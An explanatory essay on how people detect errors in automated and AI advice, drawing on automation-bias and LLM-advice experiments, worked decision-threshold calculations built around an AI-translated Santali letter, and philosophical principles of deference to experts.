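Their results can be read as hit rates and false-alarm rates, like the results of an AI checking its own work. Here, the hit rate is the share of the advisor's wrong answers that users reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its right answers that they reject.

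### Missing errors in plain view

People can miss an automated advisor's errors even when the evidence is on the screen in front of them. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to steer, respond when a gauge entered its danger zone, and report when they passed certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

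The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. Researchers call missing an event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission. They call the tendency to make these errors automation bias.

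The students therefore caught about 35% of the wrong instructions. They thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain why they missed so many errors. Still, students who thought the aid was wrong more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong instructions.

People may find it especially hard to notice an advisor's errors when its reliability is constant. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, participants detected far fewer of the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

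In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias are both largely problems of attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling. They may not look at a gauge, or may look without taking in what it shows.

Paying more attention helps people notice errors only if they have information to check the advice against. A pilot who doubts the computer can check the gauge, but a reader who doubts a translation from Santali can't check it against the original without knowing the language.

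### With and without the raw data

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports a set of experiments that separates these two situations. Students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged containers of the product as faulty. They decided whether to send each one back for reworking, and they also had arithmetic problems to solve.

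The alarm always caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty to create five groups, in which an alarm was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The students practised first and then learned the exact figures.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not inspect the containers, so their position was much like that of someone with a single source. They knew the alarm's overall reliability but had no evidence about whether any particular alarm was right. When alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 of 21 students acted on nearly all of them. When alarms were right half the time or less, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and the remaining three acted on nearly all.

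Acting on only some of the alarms can make students less accurate than acting on all of them. If alarms are right 70% of the time, a student who acts on all of them is right 70% of the time, while a student who acts on a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Without evidence about individual alarms, students will on average ignore the same share of real alarms as false ones, so their hit rate can't reliably exceed their false-alarm rate.

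In the second experiment, another 80 students could check each alarm against an always accurate image of the heat inside the container. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do arithmetic. The group whose alarms were right only 10% of the time still checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. The group whose alarms were right 30% of the time made the right decision 95% of the time. Without the image, the best available policies would have averaged 90% and 70%.

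Students checked less when the alarm was usually right. In the group whose alarms were right 90% of the time, the most common response was to act without checking. These students made the right decision 87% of the time, slightly less often than if they had acted on every alarm, because they didn't act on some real ones.

Making each check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only a little. Adding a third task had a clearer effect. Students whose alarms were right 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. Students also checked less often when the alarm stayed silent. In the group where the container was good in 93% of silent cases, students checked about 9% of those cases with the extra task, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

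Skitka's students also had accurate evidence to consult, but they followed most of the wrong instructions. One likely explanation is that their aid was right 94% of the time, so they had much less reason to check than students whose alarms were mostly false. Being able to check seems to help most when people expect errors and have time to look for them.

Young children seem to have a related problem when they hear from only one person. When two people disagree, preschool children usually prefer the one who has been right before. But in a 2014 paper, *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants*, Kimberly Vanderbilt, Gail Heyman and David Liu found that young children often believe a person who has been wrong before if nobody contradicts that person. The students in the chemical plant had no second opinion either, but many of them stopped acting on an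 alarm with a poor record, so they ignored real alarms as well as false ones.

### Following wrong answers from language models

Language models, unlike alarms, explain their answers, but people still follow many of their wrong answers. In 2026, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

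Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They therefore rejected about 20% of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and 7% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers than those who worked alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

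The 79.8% probably overstates how easily the AI would mislead people in general, because it covers only those who chose to consult it, and people who could see the solution themselves had less reason to ask. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer. However, the puzzles were in one respect an easy test of error detection, because each question contained everything needed to find the right answer.

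Teachers and other experts are better at noticing an AI's errors when they have good evidence and a warning. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to watch 12 educational videos and score each on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. The experts then saw an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been deliberately changed by at least two points.

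The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors included in the final analysis, and with 10% of the scores that were right or nearly right. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. The conditions were favourable because the experts had already watched the videos and formed their own opinions, and the researchers had excluded any planted error that the experts couldn't have detected from the video alone.

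A video lesson on cell division mistakenly put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. None of the 12 experts objected when they first scored it, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI caught the mistake. If it had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to doubt it based on the experts' scores.

Noticing an error is also different from acting on it. The experts changed their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was right. Because they had scored the videos beforehand, keeping their scores usually protected them from planted errors, but it also meant they made little use of the AI when it was right.

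The table compares these results with two others. For Skitka's students, the figure for right instructions is the share of correctly announced events that they didn't respond to correctly. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, which covered law, medicine and an invented language, participants had no source except the AI they were questioning.

| Study | Evidence besides the AI's answer | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Ratio |
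|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Accurate gauges and a map | 35% | 6% | 6 |
| Dong and colleagues | The video | 44% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Shaw and Nave | The puzzle itself | 20% | 7% | 2.8 |
| Recchia and colleagues | None, but users could question the AI | 38% | 18% | 2.1 |

The ratio shows how much more often users rejected wrong advice than right advice. It was lowest for people with only one source. The tasks and advisors differed so much that the exact order of the ratios may not mean much, but a low ratio would be expected when users have little information for judging the advice. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study rejected a fair number of wrong answers, partly because they rejected more answers in general.

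### What people say about checking

Many people say they check AI output for mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,503 Americans by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time, and 13% said they always did.

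Their methods mostly depend on having another source. A quarter of the 890 said they compared the AI's answers with other sources, most commonly search engines and websites. Some asked a person who knew the subject. The reader of the Santali letter can't do any of this. A few people compared several AI tools, which adds less independent evidence than it appears to.

Another 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for such a sign may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot. A reader would see no such sign in a sentence where the uncle sells a field instead of renting it out.

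Some respondents said they had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the AI. This could be complacency or a reasonable response to a long run of right answers. Others didn't think checking was worth the time. One admitted, "I actually have never checked the results out of laziness."

These answers don't show how many errors people catch, since someone who rereads one answer in ten can truthfully say they check sometimes. The share they catch depends on how often they check and how well. A user who checks half of an AI's answers, chosen at random, and notices 44% of the errors in them will catch 22% of all its errors. The survey is also from 2025, and people's habits may have changed since.

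### When errors are rare

Even a user who detects errors fairly well can be mistaken most of the times they doubt an answer. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a user detects errors as well as Dong and colleagues' experts did. The user catches 44% of the 50 errors, or 22, and misses 28. The user also doubts 10% of the 950 right answers, or 95. Of the 117 answers the user doubts, only 19% are wrong.

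In general, if *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of doubts that are justified is

$$\frac{eh}{eh+(1-e)f}$$

The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more accurate while the user's rates stay the same.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers doubted | Doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
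| 200 | 88 | 112 | 80 | 52% |
| 50 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 99 | 4% |

If only one answer in 1,000 were wrong, the user would doubt more than 200 right answers for every error they caught.

These doubts are still useful for deciding what to check first. If a Santali speaker had time to check 117 of 1,000 sentences, a random selection would contain about six of the 50 errors, while the 117 sentences the user doubted would contain 22. The doubts are much less useful for deciding which answers are wrong. If the 1,000 answers were all yes or no and the user reversed every one they doubted, they would correct 22 errors and create 95 new ones, lowering accuracy from 95% to about 88%. At these rates of doubt, reversing doubted answers improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 19% of the time.

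The answers the user accepts are only slightly more likely to be right than the rest of the AI's output taken as a whole. Of the 883 accepted answers, 3.2% are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. Switching to an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would remove 40 of the 50 errors, almost twice as many as the user catches.

The table is probably too optimistic about rare errors, because it assumes people stay equally alert as errors become rarer. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 AI scores in their experiment, so the experts often encountered errors. The students in the chemical plant checked far fewer alarms when nine in ten were right than when most were false. People who receive one wrong answer in a hundred may well catch fewer than 44% of the errors.

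### What has improved detection

Several changes have helped people detect errors, while some obvious remedies have not.

| Change | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data (Manzey and colleagues) | When alarms were right 30% of the time, 95% of decisions were right, compared with at most about 70% on average without it | In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students did about a fifth less arithmetic |
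| Pay for right answers, with feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Users rejected 42% of wrong answers instead of 20% | Somebody has to know the right answers |
| Teaching people about automation bias (Skitka) | Users followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions instead of 3.84 | They missed as many unannounced events as before |
| Telling people they must verify (Skitka) | Users followed 3.31 of six wrong instructions, not a reliable improvement on 3.84 | – |
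| Adding the word "Verify" to instructions, or a second person (Skitka) | No measurable effect | The second person's time |

Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback together on 450 people recruited online. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected more of the AI's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones (8%, compared with 12% for the other participants). So they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible.

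Feedback is hard to use when an AI is the only source. People who learned that they had got a puzzle wrong could think harder about the next one. The reader of the letter could get similar feedback by practising on sentences that the aunt had already translated, but thinking harder doesn't help someone who knows no Santali recognise a wrong verb.

Skitka's results on training come from another flight simulator experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The most effective training explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Telling students to check every instruction wasn't reliably better than telling them they could check. Adding a second student also made no difference, even though both were responsible for watching the instruments. The second student had multiplication problems to do too, and people often make less effort when they share a task.

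Allowing more time may help people notice an AI's errors, though the evidence is weak. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When they consulted the AI, they rejected 28% of its wrong answers and 33% of its right ones, so they showed no sign of telling the two apart. Participants without a time limit rejected 25% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

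People also stayed more alert in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments when the advisor's reliability varied. Removing other tasks is a more practical way to get the same benefit, because users wouldn't want a translation system to get worse from time to time just to keep them attentive.

Apart from access to raw data, all these changes help people make better use of information they already have. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that calling the problem "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, because people miss errors for many different reasons. Training and new procedures are popular responses, but they address only some of those reasons and would do little for someone who can't read the original.

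### Trusting too little

The same experiments also give reasons to doubt that people generally rely on automation too much. Skitka's students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.7 without it, even though the aid caused new kinds of error. When most alarms were false, the students in the chemical plant ignored many of them if they had no way to check. In the second experiment, where they could check, they checked almost all of these alarms but did worse at their arithmetic as a result.

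In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the AI solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it, although the AI was wrong about half the time. At these rates, access would have helped as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. The advantage disappeared in the experiment with pay and feedback, where people solved 63% of the puzzles with the AI available and 64% without it. The AI was still wrong half the time, and people who made more effort had less to gain from it.

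In two studies, people gave a useful AI advisor too little weight. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study left most of their scores unchanged when the AI was right, and the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study would have done better if they had always believed the AI.

People may also find it easier to follow a warning than to dismiss it. When alarms were right 90% of the time, the students in the chemical plant often acted on them without checking, accepting a 10% risk of a mistake. When alarms were right 10% of the time, ignoring them carried the same risk, but students checked most of them anyway. The payments penalized both mistakes equally. Günzler and Manzey describe the same pattern in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, where people accept a little uncertainty when they comply with an alarm but not when they contradict it.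 The students may have thought that missing a faulty container would be worse than reworking a good one, or they may have preferred acting to doing nothing.

Following wrong advice counts as overreliance only if the user had a better option. Skitka's students overrelied on the aid when they followed an instruction that the gauges contradicted, because they could have looked at the gauges. A reader who believes an AI's mistranslation of a sentence has also failed to detect an error. But if the AI gets most such sentences right and the reader has no evidence against this one, believing it may have been the best choice.

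## Acting on advice whose errors cannot be ruled out

After running every available check, the reader of the Santali letter still has to decide whether to act on the translation. Suppose that in the translation, the uncle tells the reader to send an agent a $200 deposit on the field this month to get $10 off the price. If the AI missed a negation and the uncle actually wrote not to pay this agent, a reader who sends the deposit will lose the $200.

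Let *p* be the probability that the translation is right, *G* the gain from following it if it is right, and *L* the loss if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. Following the advice pays on average if

$$pG>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If following correct advice gains $10 and following wrong advice loses $200, following it gains money on average only if the probability *p* that it is correct exceeds 200/210, or about 95.2%. If an AI gets such advice right 95% of the time, following it loses an average of 50 cents.

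Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (*The threshold model revisited*, 2018) add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment. A reader who minds losing a dollar twice as much as missing out on one would count the $200 loss as $400, which raises the threshold to 97.6%. They also warn against counting the same thing in both the probabilities and the outcomes. A reader who counted the loss as less than $200 because the AI is rarely wrong would be counting the AI's reliability twice, since 1 − *p* already includes it.

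### When a check is worth its cost

Let *e* be the probability of an error, *h* and *f* the check's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and *c* its cost. Compared with sending the money unchecked, the check is worth

$$ehL-(1-e)fG-c$$

The first term is the loss the check avoids, and the second is the gain it forfeits when the reader rejects a correct translation. Dong and colleagues measured a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With an error probability of 5%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.44 × 200, or $4.40, and the second is $0.95, so the check is worth up to $3.45 to someone who would otherwise send the money. At that error probability, though, doing nothing is better than sending the money, and the check is worth only $2.95 more than doing nothing.

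These rates are optimistic for someone who can't read the letter. Recchia and colleagues' participants, who could only question the AI, had rates of 38% and 18%. At those rates, the check is worth about $1.60.

A check is worthless if the user would do the same thing whatever the result. The National Academies give the example of a patient whose probability of heart disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat this patient either way. If the threshold were 95%, the doctor would treat the patient only after an abnormal result.

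The table shows the average result for three possible losses if the AI is right 95% of the time and the gain is $10. Doing nothing always gives $0. The imperfect check uses Dong and colleagues' rates, and the Santali speaker is always right. The figures exclude the cost of either check.

| Loss if wrong | Follow unchecked | Follow if the imperfect check raises no doubt | Follow if a Santali speaker agrees |
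|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $8.50 | $7.99 | $9.50 |
| $200 | −$0.50 | $2.95 | $9.50 |
| $2,000 | −$90.50 | −$47.45 | $9.50 |

The imperfect check helps only in the middle row. When little is at stake, its false alarms cost more than the errors it catches, and when a lot is at stake, the errors it misses cost too much. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents that can verify a stored memory before using it. In the letter's case, a check of this quality, even a free one, helps only if the loss is between about $43 and $305. A perfect check helps however large the loss is, because the reader never acts on a wrong translation.

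If the speaker charges $5, the best policy depends on *p*. Below 50%, the reader should ignore the advice, because the possible gain doesn't cover the fee. Between 50% and 97.5%, the speaker is worth paying. Above 97.5%, the reader should follow the advice without asking. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds of this kind for medical tests.

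*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) found the same structure for language models that use an easy check, such as self-consistency, to decide when to use a reliable but more demanding one. If the easy check gives every sentence 95%, it can't show which ones to take to the speaker, even if it is well calibrated. The paper's method also sends the reliable check a few randomly chosen answers that it would otherwise have accepted or rejected. A reader who paid only for help with doubtful sentences would never find out that some of the others were wrong.

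Extra checking soon costs more than it saves. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule by which the extra cost of a more thorough check should not exceed the loss times the error probability times the extra share of errors detected. Raising that share from 44% to 50% is therefore worth at most 60 cents here. A check also reduces only the risk it covers, so even a perfect translation won't help if the uncle doesn't own the field.

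AI models can also misjudge whether a check is worth its cost. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test an imperfect collaborator, and skipping the test was the best choice in 32. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it. *HALLMARK* (2026), which studies language models that check citations, concludes that these models raise false alarms, so they are worth using mainly where errors are common or a person reviews what they flag.

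The opposite mistake is to stop checking because the advice sounds decisive. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies people who receive AI advice of known reliability and can then pay for more information. The advice never makes the final decision worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, but it can if there are three. In the paper's example, a doctor who would have ordered a useful test before choosing a treatment becomes sure enough from the advice to skip it. The doctor saves the cost of the test, but the patient gets worse decisions on average.

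### When the AI's accuracy is unknown

All of these calculations require *p*, which a user with one source rarely knows. Suppose the reader's only evidence is the spot test in which the AI translated twenty sentences correctly. The reader could use that result to make a decision in several ways.

One approach is to make a single best estimate. If the reader thought every level of accuracy equally likely before the test, then after 20 right answers out of 20, the probability that the next sentence is right is (20 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 95.5%. This is barely above the threshold for sending $200, which 19 right answers out of 19 would have met exactly. Someone who wants the best average result from a single decision needs only this estimate, not a measure of its uncertainty. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a "blind" user, who can't see how reliable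 an AI is on a given task and adopts it if its average payoff across tasks is good enough.

Another approach is to keep a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes this as representing belief by a set of probabilities. After the spot test, the range might run from 86% to 100%. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst average result across that range. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) identifies this rule with the precautionary principle, understood as judging a policy by the opinion of the most pessimistic expert.

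Under default trust, the reader may simply believe the translation, because a perfect spot test gives no reason for doubt.

These approaches can recommend three different actions. Suppose the agent would also accept a $20 deposit, which takes $2 off the price.

| Option | Default trust (100%) | Best estimate (95.5%) | Cautious rule (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send $200 | **$10.00** | $0.45 | −$19.40 |
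| Send $20 | $2.00 | **$1.00** | −$1.08 |
| Send nothing | $0 | $0 | **$0** |

More permissive rules don't settle which option to choose. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, discusses one called E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Sending nothing is best below 90.9%, sending $20 is best between 90.9% and 95.7%, and sending $200 is best above 95.7%, so the rule allows all three.

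Default trust helps least here because it ignores the stakes. Its defenders could reply that the reader can have a right to believe the uncle's message without having a right to bet $200 on it. That seems correct, but it means the reader needs to estimate the probability that the message is true after all.

The best estimate depends on what the reader assumed before the test. If that assumption were more pessimistic, by the equivalent of one extra mistake, the estimate would fall to 91.3% and sending $200 would lose $8.26 on average. Sending $20 would still be barely profitable. The cautious rule avoids relying on one starting assumption, but it depends heavily on where the range ends. Without a spot test, the range would be 0% to 100%, and a reader following the rule would do nothing however good the AI was. For a decision this close, the best estimate depends too much on the starting assumption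 to justify sending $200, and the smaller deposit is easier to defend.

### Letting the AI's probabilities decide

The reader could instead adopt the probability the AI gives for each sentence. Philosophers call this deferring to an expert. The simplest principle of deference, Reflection, requires anyone who learns that the expert gives a claim a 90% probability to do the same. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is too strict when experts are unsure whether their own opinions deserve deference.

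One of their examples fits the letter. Suppose the reader thinks the uncle is equally likely to be selling the field or renting it out. The reader knows that the AI will give 90% to a sale if he is selling, and 80% to a rental if he is renting. The AI would give 90% to a sale only if he were selling, so a reader who sees that figure can be 100% certain of a sale, not just 90%. This violates Reflection, even though the AI is clearly worth following.

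Under New Reflection, a weaker principle, the reader adopts the probabilities the expert would have after learning what its own probabilities were. This is too weak. An AI that always gives 80% to the wrong reading would become certain of the truth if it learned which probabilities it had given, so the principle allows the reader to defer to that AI.

Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between these two, which they call Value. A person defers to an expert if, for any decision, they would rather let the expert's probabilities choose than choose for themselves. The gains and losses are still the person's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust:

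$$E_{\text{user}}\big(X\mid E_{\text{AI}}(X)\ge t\big)\ge t\quad\text{for every quantity }X\text{ and number }t$$

Here *X* could be the price of the field, or 1 if the field is for sale and 0 if it isn't. The condition is that if the user learns that the AI's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, the user's own estimate must be at least *t* too. The AI in the first example meets this condition, but the AI that favours the wrong reading doesn't.

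Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the AI's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives another proof of this result. Expecting a better score on one measure isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues construct a case in which a person expects the expert to have a better Brier score on every claim, but shouldn't let the expert make every decision.

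A user with one decision to make needs to know much less. Suppose the reader will send the $200 whenever the AI states at least 95.2% confidence. This policy does at least as well as always sending or never sending if two things are true:

- At least 95.2% of the translations with that much stated confidence are right.
- At most 95.2% of the translations with less stated confidence are right.

To establish the first with a spot test, the reader would need known translations of about 60 sentences on which the AI was that confident, and the AI would have to translate them all correctly. Some models would fail. In one test, only 81% of GPT-5.6-sol's most confident answers were right, and at that accuracy the reader would lose about $30 on average by sending the money.

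A person can defer to an expert without copying the expert's estimates. In an example from *local trust*, a post on the website LessWrong, a person who initially puts the chance of rain at 40% would rather let a forecaster choose their bets than rely on that estimate. But when the forecaster says 75%, the person's own estimate rises to 70%, and betting on 70% is better than letting the forecaster choose.

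In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) likewise argues that a reliable AI's output should add to a user's own reasons instead of replacing them. Lange lists four grounds for withholding deference: the question is outside the areas where people have validated the AI, the AI shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence the AI probably didn't consider. A user with only one source won't hear from an authority that disagrees, and users usually learn about the first two grounds from other people. But evidence the AI didn't consider can come from the user's own life. For example, a reader who remembers the uncle complaining about this agent has good reason to doubt the translation.

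### Reducing the loss

When users can't raise *p* to the threshold, they can often lower the threshold by reducing what they stand to lose. The table shows some alternatives to sending the $200 at once, with invented but plausible terms.

| Option | If the translation is right | If it is wrong | Average if *p* is 95% | Pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send $200 now | +$10 | −$200 | −$0.50 | 95.2% |
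| Send $20, then $180 once the uncle signs a receipt | +$10 | −$20 | $8.50 | 66.7% |
| Pay $3 for a service that holds the $200 until the uncle confirms | +$7 | −$3 | $6.50 | 30% |
| Wait to ask the uncle in person, for half the discount | +$5 | $0 | $4.75 | 0% |
| Pay a Santali speaker $5 first | +$5 | −$5 | $4.50 | 50% |

Sending $20 first works well because it limits the loss and produces feedback before the reader risks the rest. The feedback has to reach the reader without going through the AI. If the uncle acknowledges the money in another Santali letter and the same AI translates it, the reader learns little. A signature would be more useful because the reader may recognise it. The uncle also has to reply before the offer expires.

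The service that holds the money does the least harm among the options that commit the whole deposit. It is the best choice in the table if *p* is between 60% and 85%, and the reader can see that it is reasonable without knowing *p* precisely.

Waiting helps only if new information arrives. A reader who waits a month and then rereads the same translation has lost the discount and learned nothing. Suspending judgement about the translation doesn't avoid the decision, because the reader will still either send the money or not.

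An independent source is worth more when it can be used for many decisions, even if it looks expensive for a single letter. If the reader expects twenty similar decisions, a reliable Santali speaker is worth up to $9.50 for each, or $190 in all, and the speaker's corrections would also give the AI a track record. A dictionary might be enough if the decision depends on one verb. A second AI is cheaper but adds less. With the accuracy and correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, its agreement lowers the chance of error from 8% to about 5%, still just above the 4.8% limit for sending $200.

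### The cost of refusing

Doing nothing is often harmful, although it was harmless in the deposit example. Suppose the letter seems to warn that the well is unsafe. Boiling the water costs $1 in fuel, and drinking it untreated will cost the family $100 in medical bills if the translation is right. Boiling therefore saves $99 in that case and wastes $1 otherwise, so the family should boil the water if the translation has more than a 1% chance of being right. At a 50% chance, refusing to act on the unverified translation leaves the family $49 worse off on average than boiling.

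Advice that may be wrong is still worth following when the alternative is a guess. If someone has to choose between two dates for a family wedding and has no idea which is right, an AI that is right 60% of the time is worth following. According to *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a worker who disagrees with an AI should switch to its answer if their confidence in their own is lower than the AI's accuracy. The threshold for switching falls if an employer penalises people for relying on AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy. Workers who are between 70% and 80% sure of their own answers will then keep them, although switching would make them right more often.

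A demand for certainty can therefore do more damage than the errors it prevents, especially where people have no other help. This argument is strong when the user knows that the loss from a wrong answer is small. It is weaker when the user's information about the stakes also comes from the AI. If the translation had promised $1,000 off the price instead of $10, the threshold for sending the deposit would have fallen from 95% to 17%, but the translation would have been the reader's only evidence of the $1,000 discount. In that case, *p* must be the probability that the translation is right about both the size of the discount and the instruction to pay, and a surprisingly generous offer is a reason to lower it.
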